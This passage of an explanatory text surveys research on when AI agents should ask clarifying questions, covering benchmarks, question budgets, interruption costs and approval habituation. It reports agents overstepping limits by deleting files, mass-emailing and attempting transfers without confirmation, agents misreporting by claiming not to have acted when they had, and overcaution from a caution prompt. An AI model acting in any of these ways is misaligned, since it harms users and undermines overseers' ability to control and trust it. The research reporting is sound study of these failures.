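Language models do not seem to hold back more when an action would change something. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces and other settings. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task, but in the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the data means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent succeeds on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

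The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs. For high-stakes actions that the user had not clearly thought through, the best score was 53.3%. On average, models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, although an agent that took irreversibility into account should have been more careful with tasks that involved changes.

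Gemini 3 Flash was asked to archive a single file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. It did so without asking for confirmation, and also deleted the archive it had just made. In another task, the same model turned an internal wildlife survey into a press release and sent it to every journalist and subscriber on an external list. Three other models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and failed only because the account held less than $5,000. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the cases do not show how often such failures happen.

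Agents also noticed problems too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A question asked after an irreversible step can't affect that step, even if it would have been the best question to ask just before. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user they had not.

Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check that the request was clear and achievable, to be careful with irreversible actions, and to refuse or ask if a check failed. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on pairs from 40.1% to 62.9%. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59.1% to 51.2%, because the model held back on 41% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 19%. A general instruction to be careful can therefore make a reasonably balanced agent ask too often. The benchmark had no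 limit on questions, and its models predate the strongest ones available in December 2026.

### What users want to approve

The user had explicitly asked for both the deletion and the press release, but an agent may have reason to check before carrying out an instruction even when it has no doubt what the instruction means. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found in *Assistant or Actor?* that people can want such a check even for an ordinary email.

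Twenty computer science students each used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. In another, it identified the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing. The researchers considered the assignment task higher-stakes, but the students were much keener for the agent to ask before acting in the email task.

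| Average rating | Email to a professor | Submission check |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wanting the agent to ask before acting | 4.65 | 2.40 |
| Success at the task | 3.70 | 4.80 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should review the message first. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning users regret that the agent acted at all, even if it did the task well.

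The study supports only the conclusion that high stakes alone do not make people demand confirmation. The researchers suggest that irreversibility combined with visibility to outsiders explains the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate these from other differences between the tasks. They classed both tasks as irreversible, but in the submission check the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before submitting anything. The students may simply have objected to the agent taking the final step.

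All the students did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to the students first. These conditions may partly explain the students' reaction. The students also knew that the email was going to a test account, so they might have objected more strongly if it had been going to a real professor.

A request for approval can also gather information. In the database move, the agent could show the principal the email and its recipient list and ask whether to send it. This would settle the question about the recipients and let the principal check the email one last time before the agent sends it, which cannot be undone.

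## When in a task to ask

So far the agent has chosen its questions just before the principal leaves. If the principal stays within reach, the agent also has to decide when to ask. At the start of a task, it doesn't yet know which gaps matter or which it could fill by reading further. Later it knows more, but it has already done work based on its guesses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

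### How work builds up on a guess

Gulati and colleagues describe this with a simple model. The *commitment* *C(t)* is the share of the work at time *t* that depends on the missing information. The value of an answer at that time has an upper limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

An answer cannot improve work the agent has already done and cannot undo, so its value falls as that work accumulates. The value may fall faster if fitting the answer into the existing work takes effort.

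Suppose the agent sets up 20 scheduled jobs one after another, and nobody would notice a wrong time zone. The loss of 40 then comes to 2 per job. The default is wrong with probability 0.3, so an answer at the start is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12.

| Jobs already set up | Share of work committed | Value of the answer if jobs are final | Value if resetting a job costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 12 |
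| 5 | 25% | 9 | 11.25 |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 9 |

The third column matches the model exactly. The fourth is well above the model's limit, because the agent can redo its work with little effort. Commitment should therefore include only work that the agent can't redo. The answer to the question about the email recipients is worth 20 until the agent sends the email and nothing afterwards, because no earlier step depends on the list.

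The paper's formal definition of commitment is the share of actions *so far* that depend on the missing information. If the first action depends on that information, commitment is 100% and the limit is zero, even with nearly the whole task ahead. The model makes more sense if commitment is a share of all the work in the task, as in the table.

The model predicts that some questions lose their value sooner than others. A missing goal, such as the format of the final result, affects almost every action, so the value of asking about it should fall quickly. A missing input, such as the location of a file, affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring.

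### Supplying the answer at different times

Gulati and colleagues tested this on 84 tasks with missing information from the collection that Pu and colleagues built. Thirty-six came from MCP-Atlas, which tests software tool use; 30 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message with the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

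The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. In two other conditions, the agent either had complete instructions from the start or never received the information. Three models ran every task, and a fourth ran only the MCP-Atlas tasks. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs in total.

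The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of its three attempts. Each column heading gives the number of task-model combinations used to calculate the results for the inserted messages.

| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas (18) | Input, MCP-Atlas (28) | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (21) | Input, SWE-Bench Pro (24) | Goal, TheAgentCompany (65) | Input, TheAgentCompany (50) |
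|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete from start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The clearest result is for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where an answer 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as complete instructions, but by 30% most of the benefit had gone. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point fell at the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file and the models produced JSON by default. An answer at 10% prevented the mistake. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished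 in the wrong format.

The researchers conclude that answers about missing inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task. On MCP-Atlas, success was 0.36 when the information arrived at either 30% or 50% of the way through, compared with 0.33 without it, and fell below 0.33 when it arrived later. But a difference of 0.03 among 28 combinations is only about one success. The gain over never receiving the answer fell by about three quarters between 10% and 30%, for both goals and inputs. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer at 90% kept over half of its early benefit if it was about the goal and about a third if it was about an input. The results are better evidence for asking about both early than for giving each its own deadline.

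Late answers generally do no harm either, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with an answer 70% or 90% of the way through the task than with no answer, for every kind of missing information. When the missing information was a constraint, such as a date range, success was 0.68 with an answer at 90% and 0.56 without one. On TheAgentCompany, timing hardly mattered, perhaps because agents usually failed even with complete instructions.

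The samples are small. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 represents 14 successes dropping to 9, and some of those are the same task run with different models. In statistical tests, answers were clearly better than no answers only for missing goals and constraints that usually caused failure, and only up to 30% of the way through the task. For missing inputs, the tests found no clear benefit at any point. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and newer models had overtaken all four by the end of 2026.

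Delay also wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that did not appear in a run with complete instructions rose from zero at 10% to 21.7% at 90%. This probably overstates the waste, because an agent searching a database for the right table may learn something useful.

### Why some late answers still help

Other evidence confirms that late information can rescue a task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete requests for 165 web tasks and supplied the missing requirement 60% of the way through. For Claude Opus 4.5, this turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure. The other five models each gained 27 to 55 tasks and lost two to five. Searching a website again is usually easy, so in many of these tasks the agents may have done little that was hard to reverse.

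An answer from the principal late in a task helps only if the agent abandons the guess it has been working from. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models often make assumptions early, attempt a final solution too soon, and then rely on it too heavily. Their performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came over several turns instead of all at once.

Late in a task, the best use of a question may be to check an old assumption. Suppose a traveller says "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", and the traveller rejects the flight it proposes. Restarting the conversation would remove the mistake, but also everything the assistant got right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a more selective method, which estimates the probability that each earlier interpretation ruled out what the user wanted. It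 deletes an interpretation that is very probably wrong, checks a doubtful one with the user, and otherwise carries on. This reduced the average number of extra exchanges needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative tested.

### When agents ask if they choose the moment

Gulati and colleagues also ran three models on tasks from TheAgentCompany, with 100 sessions per model. The models could ask a simulated user for the missing information, and they worked with a prompt warning that critical information might be missing.

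| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

The researchers judge that these questions came far too late to help with missing goals. The MCP-Atlas results support this, but on TheAgentCompany itself an answer about the goal did not help at any point, so we cannot tell whether asking earlier would have helped in these sessions. The sessions show that a model may fail to ask even when told to. They also show that asking more often doesn't guarantee success, though the two models that asked may differ in many other ways.

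### Keeping a question in reserve

An agent can spread its limited questions over the course of a task. If it uses its last question now, it won't be able to ask when something more important comes up, so it should save that question as long as a better use is likely enough to justify waiting.

Suppose the agent in the database move has already asked about the recipients, and the principal will answer one more question at any time this evening. The time zone question is worth 12 now and will be worth 3 after 15 jobs, if the jobs are final. By then, the agent may have found customer records that fail to copy, and an answer about what to do with them would be worth 50. Let *p* be the probability of that happening. If the agent waits, it can ask about the records if they fail and about the time zone if they don't, so it should wait when:

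50p + 3(1 − p) > 12

Waiting is better when *p* is above about 19%. At 20%, it is worth 12.4, slightly more than asking now. If the agent could reset each job for a loss of 0.5, the time zone question would still be worth 9.75 later, and waiting would be better whenever *p* was above about 6%. The agent could also do the transfer before the jobs, which would let it wait without losing anything.

The agent should become less selective as the end approaches, because an unused question is worth nothing. Suppose one new doubt arises at each stage, is equally likely to be worth 2, 10 or 30, and can be settled only at that stage. If the agent saves its last question, that question is worth 14 on average with one stage still to come and 19.3 with two. The agent should therefore use its last question on a doubt worth 15 if one stage is still to come, but save it if there are two.

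Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, calculated a rule of this kind for an agent that did simulated household tasks and could call on a stronger model at any step. The rule was to ask when asking would raise the chance of success by more than a penalty multiplied by the expected number of extra requests from then on. They adjusted the penalty until expected use fitted the budget.

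On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 30% of the time without help and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took 7.8 requests on average. With the rule, it succeeded 62.5% of the time and made only one request on average. Asking whenever the current situation looked difficult also took about one request, but the agent succeeded only 42.5% of the time, because the help got it past a hard moment and it soon got stuck again. The test had only 40 tasks of each type, and a person may take longer to answer than a model, but the comparison suggests that an agent should consider what will happen after the answer. *PORA* (2026) applies the same choice, between using a resource now and saving it for later, to how much an agent reasons before each action.

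To use such a rule, an agent has to forecast its own needs, and agents do this badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict how much more of their budget a task would require. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budgets on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. These budgets covered computation and actions, not questions, but an agent with the same optimism about questions would underestimate *p* and use its last question too soon.

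Agents can also ask too few questions. In shopping tasks that Zhang and colleagues ran, agents reviewed each question before sending it, and 23% of sessions ended without any questions. The researchers then required a specific reason for blocking a question, and ruled out blocking a useful one just to save budget. The share of sessions without questions fell to 7%, and the average task score rose from 40.0 to 45.2 out of 100. The original review rule had also led agents to mistake options on a product page for the shopper's preferences, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from withholding fewer questions.

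### What a planning phase can settle

A good time to ask most questions is after the agent has read what it can and before it changes anything, because reading files commits it to nothing, while its first change may depend on a guess. Some coding tools have a mode for this. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) describes the plan mode of OpenAI's Codex, in which the agent gathers context, identifies ambiguities and proposes a plan before it writes any code. Questions about the goal belong at this stage, along with any others whose answers would change the plan.

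Some gaps appear only during the work, and *selective escalation* in *HiL Bench* means recognising them at that point. An agent may discover a rule only when it is about to break it, or notice a faulty record only when it tries to copy it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. The two agents resolved 69.4% of software problems with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The pair asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle of the task, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late. Asking earlier may have helped the pair, as may asking better questions.

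In the original database move, the principal is leaving, so the agent would lose any question it held in reserve. It can instead ask in advance about a problem that may never happen: "If some records won't copy, should I stop or carry on without them?" If there is a 20% chance that some records won't copy, and the answer would then be worth 50, the question is worth 10 now. Asking about the old copy is worth only 6, so the agent should ask this question instead. But it can do this only for a problem it can foresee.

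## What a question costs the principal

Every question counts as one against the budget, but picking one of two options takes the principal less effort than working through a page of technical detail. Each question takes time to read and answer, breaks the principal's concentration on other work, and delays the task if the agent stops to wait. If questions come too often, the principal may start approving whatever the agent proposes without reading it. Psychologists call this loss of attention through repetition *habituation*.

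An agent can weigh the principal's time, lost concentration and delay against the value of information (VoI) of the answer. Habituation to questions also makes the principal's later answers less reliable and therefore less valuable.

### Acting, asking or leaving someone alone

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) includes the burden of a question in the decision whether to ask it. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's emails and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then acted, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility.

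The utilities in this table are invented.

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these figures, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 22%, act if it is above 89%, and ask in between. If the user is busy with other work, so that a question lowers the utility by a further 0.1 whether or not the user wants an appointment, LookOut should ask only between 33% and 78%. The busier the user is, the more often LookOut should decide without asking.

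Horvitz also considered when to interrupt. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. If the user ignored its question, LookOut eventually withdrew it, but waited longer before withdrawing it if the user was more likely to want the help. Horvitz describes a working design but does not test whether LookOut's questions left people better off.

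### Faster work and more stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke measured how interruptions affect the person interrupted. Their 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager answering emails after a holiday. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message with questions about every two minutes. The questions were about the personnel department in one set and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. Participants rated their workload on a 20-point scale after each set.

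| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people finished the emails faster when someone kept interrupting them. They made no more errors, though their emails were slightly shorter. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this makes them more stressed. If the researchers had measured only time and errors, they would have missed the stress.

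Questions about the participants' own task were roughly as stressful as questions about hot dogs, so an agent should not assume its question is less disruptive just because it is about work the principal cares about.

In *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, Conard and Marsh found the opposite effect on speed. Among 110 undergraduates doing a jigsaw puzzle, those who worked without interruption were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The two studies may conflict because people can shorten an email but cannot leave pieces out of a jigsaw. The difference between one interruption and several was not statistically significant. If the first interruption does most of the harm, treating every question as equally disruptive overstates the harm of the later ones. Both studies used short tasks, though, and neither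 involved an agent asking about work it was doing for the person.

### The wait for an answer

How long a question delays the work depends less on the question than on whether the principal is there to answer it. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can hold up an overnight job until morning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep stopping for approval.

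In auto mode, an automatic check replaces most of these approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers, people who use this mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of the increase may come from less waiting, but these people chose to switch and may already have been more productive or ambitious.

### Charging more for a bad question

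To compare agents, researchers need a measure of burden that they can calculate from a conversation. Zhang and colleagues propose a *user-attention cost*, which charges one unit for each optional question and adds two surcharges. The language model that serves as their judge gives each question a readability score *r* from 0 to 20 as well as its value score *v* from 0 to 10. The total for a session is:

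A = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

The sum covers all optional questions in the session. The general formula weights each surcharge, but the researchers set both weights to 1, so a question costs between 1 and 3 units.

Suppose the agent in the database move asks, "Should the email go to all customers, or only to those with active accounts?" If the judge gives this question 16 for readability and 8 for value, it costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Suppose the agent also asks, "Is the database on the old server?" This might get 19 for readability because it is easier to read, but only 1 for value because the agent could look up the answer. It would then cost 1 + 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.95 units. Under a simple count, the two questions would cost the same, and under a measure based on length, the second would cost less.

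The value score resembles VoI but is not the same. The judge's instructions for customer service do not mention how bad a wrong choice would be, so a question about the date format could score as highly as one about the email recipients. The instructions for shopping tasks are closer to VoI because they tell the judge to compare asking with the best the agent could do without asking.

The formula also covers only part of the burden, because it leaves out how long the agent waits, what the principal was doing when the question arrived, and how many approvals the principal has already given that day.

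### Whether people agree with the charge

Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on 120 pairs of conversations. Two professional annotators, who didn't know the scores, read each pair and chose which conversation seemed more tiring overall and which had the more burdensome questions. In 60 pairs, the conversations had different numbers of questions. In the other 60, they had the same number and were similar in length, but their attention costs differed by at least half a unit.

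The number of questions is a poor guide to how tiring a conversation is. When two conversations had the same number of questions, annotators picked the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of the judgements where they expressed a preference (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 84.9%, against 50% by chance). When the numbers differed, annotators said the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome questions 90.8% of the time, but they found it more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

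Most of the agreement came from the value score, which on its own matched the annotators' overall judgements 73.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for readability and 56.7% for the number of words in the questions. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. But the paired conversations differed much more in value than in readability, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of readability.

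Only two annotators took part, and they read transcripts of other people's conversations instead of answering the questions themselves. The result supports using the measure to rank conversations, but it does not establish that a question scored at 2 units is twice as burdensome as one scored at 1.

### What a small budget gives up

The main experiment covered eight models and 382 tasks in four domains: retail, airline and telecom customer service, and online shopping. Each model attempted each task three times. Another language model played the user, who began with a general goal and revealed details only when the agent asked. The table shows average results, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

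| Limit on optional questions | Attention cost saved | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is a better guide to a question budget than the share of total reward, because it measures only what the questions contributed and starts at zero for an agent that asks none. The share of total reward understates the loss from a small budget. An agent that asks nothing already earns 72% of the reward, because it can do many tasks, or parts of them, with the information it has. Asking adds 14 points, from 35.4 to 49.4, and a limit of one question gives up about half of that gain.

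The averages combine very different results across domains. In online shopping, one question kept 93% of the gain, partly because agents often asked about several requirements in one message. In the three customer-service domains, one question kept only 20% to 35%.

Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. With a limit of one, questions added 5.8 points of reward per unit of attention. The extra questions that agents asked when a limit of three was lifted added only 1.8 points per unit. Lifting that limit is therefore worthwhile unless the user would give up more than about two points of reward to save a unit of attention. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%, and a value-of-information rule did not reduce it at all.

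These savings apply only to optional questions. Without a limit, agents also averaged 3.4 requests per session that the rules required, such as identity checks. When Zhang and colleagues applied a one-unit penalty to each of those too, the savings fell to about 38%, 27% and 17%. Customers may not care which of the messages they have to answer were mandatory.

### Checking a question against earlier answers

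A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't improve them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step called *memory-guided review*. Before the model asks an optional question, it reads the user's earlier replies, stored word for word, along with a summary of the task and recent evidence. It then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the answer is already known or a tool could find it.

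Under the same limits, adding the review reduced the demand on the principal's attention by a further 12.7% and reward by 0.8 points. Agents asked 20% fewer low-value questions (scored 4 or less) but only 5% fewer high-value ones (scored 8 or more). They earned about the same reward as agents that took up as much of the principal's attention without the review.

Without a memory of stored replies, the model dropped good and bad questions at similar rates when it reviewed them, and it earned less reward for the same amount of the principal's attention. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra without memory often asked for a phone number that the user had already given. The review adds about 15,000 tokens and eight seconds to each session.

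The improvement in question value is less certain than the savings. The judge agreed with human annotators on 90% of held-out comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. A judge from another company's model family agreed with the annotators on value only 77% of the time, and the improvement in value based on its scores was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Good askers and missing requirements

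Models differed widely in how much they gained from their questions. With no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra earned 7.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, Grok-4.6 earned 7.3, and no other model earned more than 3.3. Asking more often did not always lead to larger gains. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 optional questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9, although it also exchanged about 12 messages per session that the rules required.

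A principal should allow more questions to models that use them efficiently. When each unit of attention was valued at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. Principals may be tempted to do the reverse and set the highest limits for the models that ask the most.

Even with no limit on questions, agents failed to ask about most of what users had left unsaid. In the shopping tasks, the opening request left out an average of 7.1 of the simulated shopper's requirements. Agents with no limit learned 31.1% of these, about two per task. A limit of three questions reduced this to 30.1% and a limit of one to 25.8%, so the limits explain little of the shortfall.

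Memory-guided review made this problem worse. The share of requirements that agents learned fell from 28.3% to 22.6%, averaged over the three limits, even though the judge rated the remaining questions more highly. Because these ratings cover only the questions an agent asks and not the ones it should have asked, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both the ratings and the share of requirements learned.

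The results also depend on how the simulated users behave. In a smaller test with 20 tasks in each customer-service domain, users followed the benchmark's original instructions instead of the stricter ones. Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost fell by nearly half. With a limit of one, memory-guided review raised the model's reward by 11.7 points with the reserved users, who followed the stricter instructions, but lowered it by 2.5 points with the users in this test. Nobody knows which kind of user is closer to real customers.

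### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from real users to analyse how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification and how often users interrupt it. It counts both per turn, a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted (16.4% of turns versus 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's summary of the study). The table shows the most common reasons for the questions and interruptions, based on samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

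| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | Claude lacked technical context or needed correcting | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could now carry on without help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, on their own | 7% |
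| To have an action approved first | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were mainly about an unclear request. Many of the others needed more than a quick reply, since a user may have to run a program to supply a test result or find an administrator to grant access. Some of the interruptions for missing context were probably answers to questions Claude should have asked. We cannot tell how many, because the category also includes corrections of plain mistakes.

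Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

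None of this shows that Claude asked good questions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks. A usage log records the question and the reply but not what would have happened without them. If a user picks the first of two approaches, Claude might have picked the same one unprompted, in which case the question added nothing. The log also omits the user's preferences on matters that never came up, so nobody can calculate the share of requirements that Claude missed. Claude also assigned the reasons in the table, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

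Before each question, the agent could record what it would do by default if it got no answer. Developers could then use the share of replies that differed from the default to estimate how often asking changed what the agent did, though not how much the change mattered.

### Approval without reading

Anthropic reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users were careless. A better test of carelessness is whether people stop dangerous commands. Hyrax, describing Anthropic's data, reports that human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automatic check stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

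The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation. But the testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, so fatigue within a session cannot be the whole explanation. The requests may also have been hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

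People seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and 3% of its permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the gap does not reflect attention alone, but it suggests that users have not stopped reading altogether.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern over months in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers did not become more lenient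 in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates during the study. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have less to say about code they approve. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had more changes waiting. An agent that needs approval from a busy person may therefore face both a longer wait and a less careful review.

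In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests, and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. An agent should therefore be wary of treating repeated approval as evidence of what its principal wants.

Habituation can reverse the ranking of questions. Suppose the agent in the database move shows the principal the recipient list and asks, "OK to send?" If the principal always catches a wrong list, the check is worth 20, as before. If the principal catches 17% of errors, it is worth 3.4. If the principal has already approved dozens of requests that evening and catches 5%, it is worth 1, less than the question about the date format. These catch rates come from dangerous commands and may be quite different for emails. But the agent can avoid some of the risk by asking which of two groups should get the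 email, because the principal cannot answer that with an automatic "yes".

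## How language models estimate and learn which question to ask

The calculations so far have assumed known probabilities and losses. A language model has to estimate those numbers itself or learn to choose good questions without them. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) built an early example, a neural network that ranked clarifying questions by how useful their expected answers would be. They used about 77,000 posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, each paired with a clarifying question and its answer. The network's rankings matched expert judgements better than those of simpler models did.

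### Estimating VoI with prompts

Dong and colleagues get a general-purpose language model to estimate the value of information (VoI) through a series of prompts:

1. The model receives a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases, and gives each a probability.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of replies, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts the user's reply under each possibility. This gives the probability of each reply.
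4. It imagines receiving each reply and estimates the probabilities of the possibilities again.
5. A program finds the best action now and after each imagined reply. The average improvement is the question's VoI.
6. The program subtracts a fixed price for asking. If the best question is still worth more than zero, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

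The fourth step is the riskiest, because the model estimates the new probabilities from scratch, and they may not be consistent with the old ones and the predicted replies. If the principal in the database move is right 90% of the time, the question about the email recipients is worthless, but a model that treats every imagined reply as certain would value it at 20.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals, diagnose a patient, predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, or buy a product based on a request with details removed. Diagnosing the patient correctly earned ten times the reward for identifying the animal. The researchers compared the VoI method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, judged for themselves when to stop, or continued until their confidence reached a threshold.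 They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds, but the VoI method needed no such tuning.

The table shows GPT-4.1's results on animals and diagnoses when each question reduced the score by 0.05 points. The score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect score would be 20 before these deductions.

| How the agent decides | Animals correct | Questions per animal | Diagnoses correct | Questions per diagnosis | Score |
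|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Judges for itself when to stop | 68% | 17.8 | 53% | 6.3 | 2.89 |
| Stops at 90% confidence | 59% | 8.5 | 65% | 6.5 | 7.84 |
| Asks ten questions | 60% | 10.0 | 78% | 10.0 | 8.30 |
| Uses VoI | 74% | 11.5 | 78% | 8.0 | 9.07 |

The agent that decided for itself when to stop asking spent an average of 0.89 points on questions in an animal game worth 1 point. It asked far fewer questions about diagnoses, where an answer could be worth much more.

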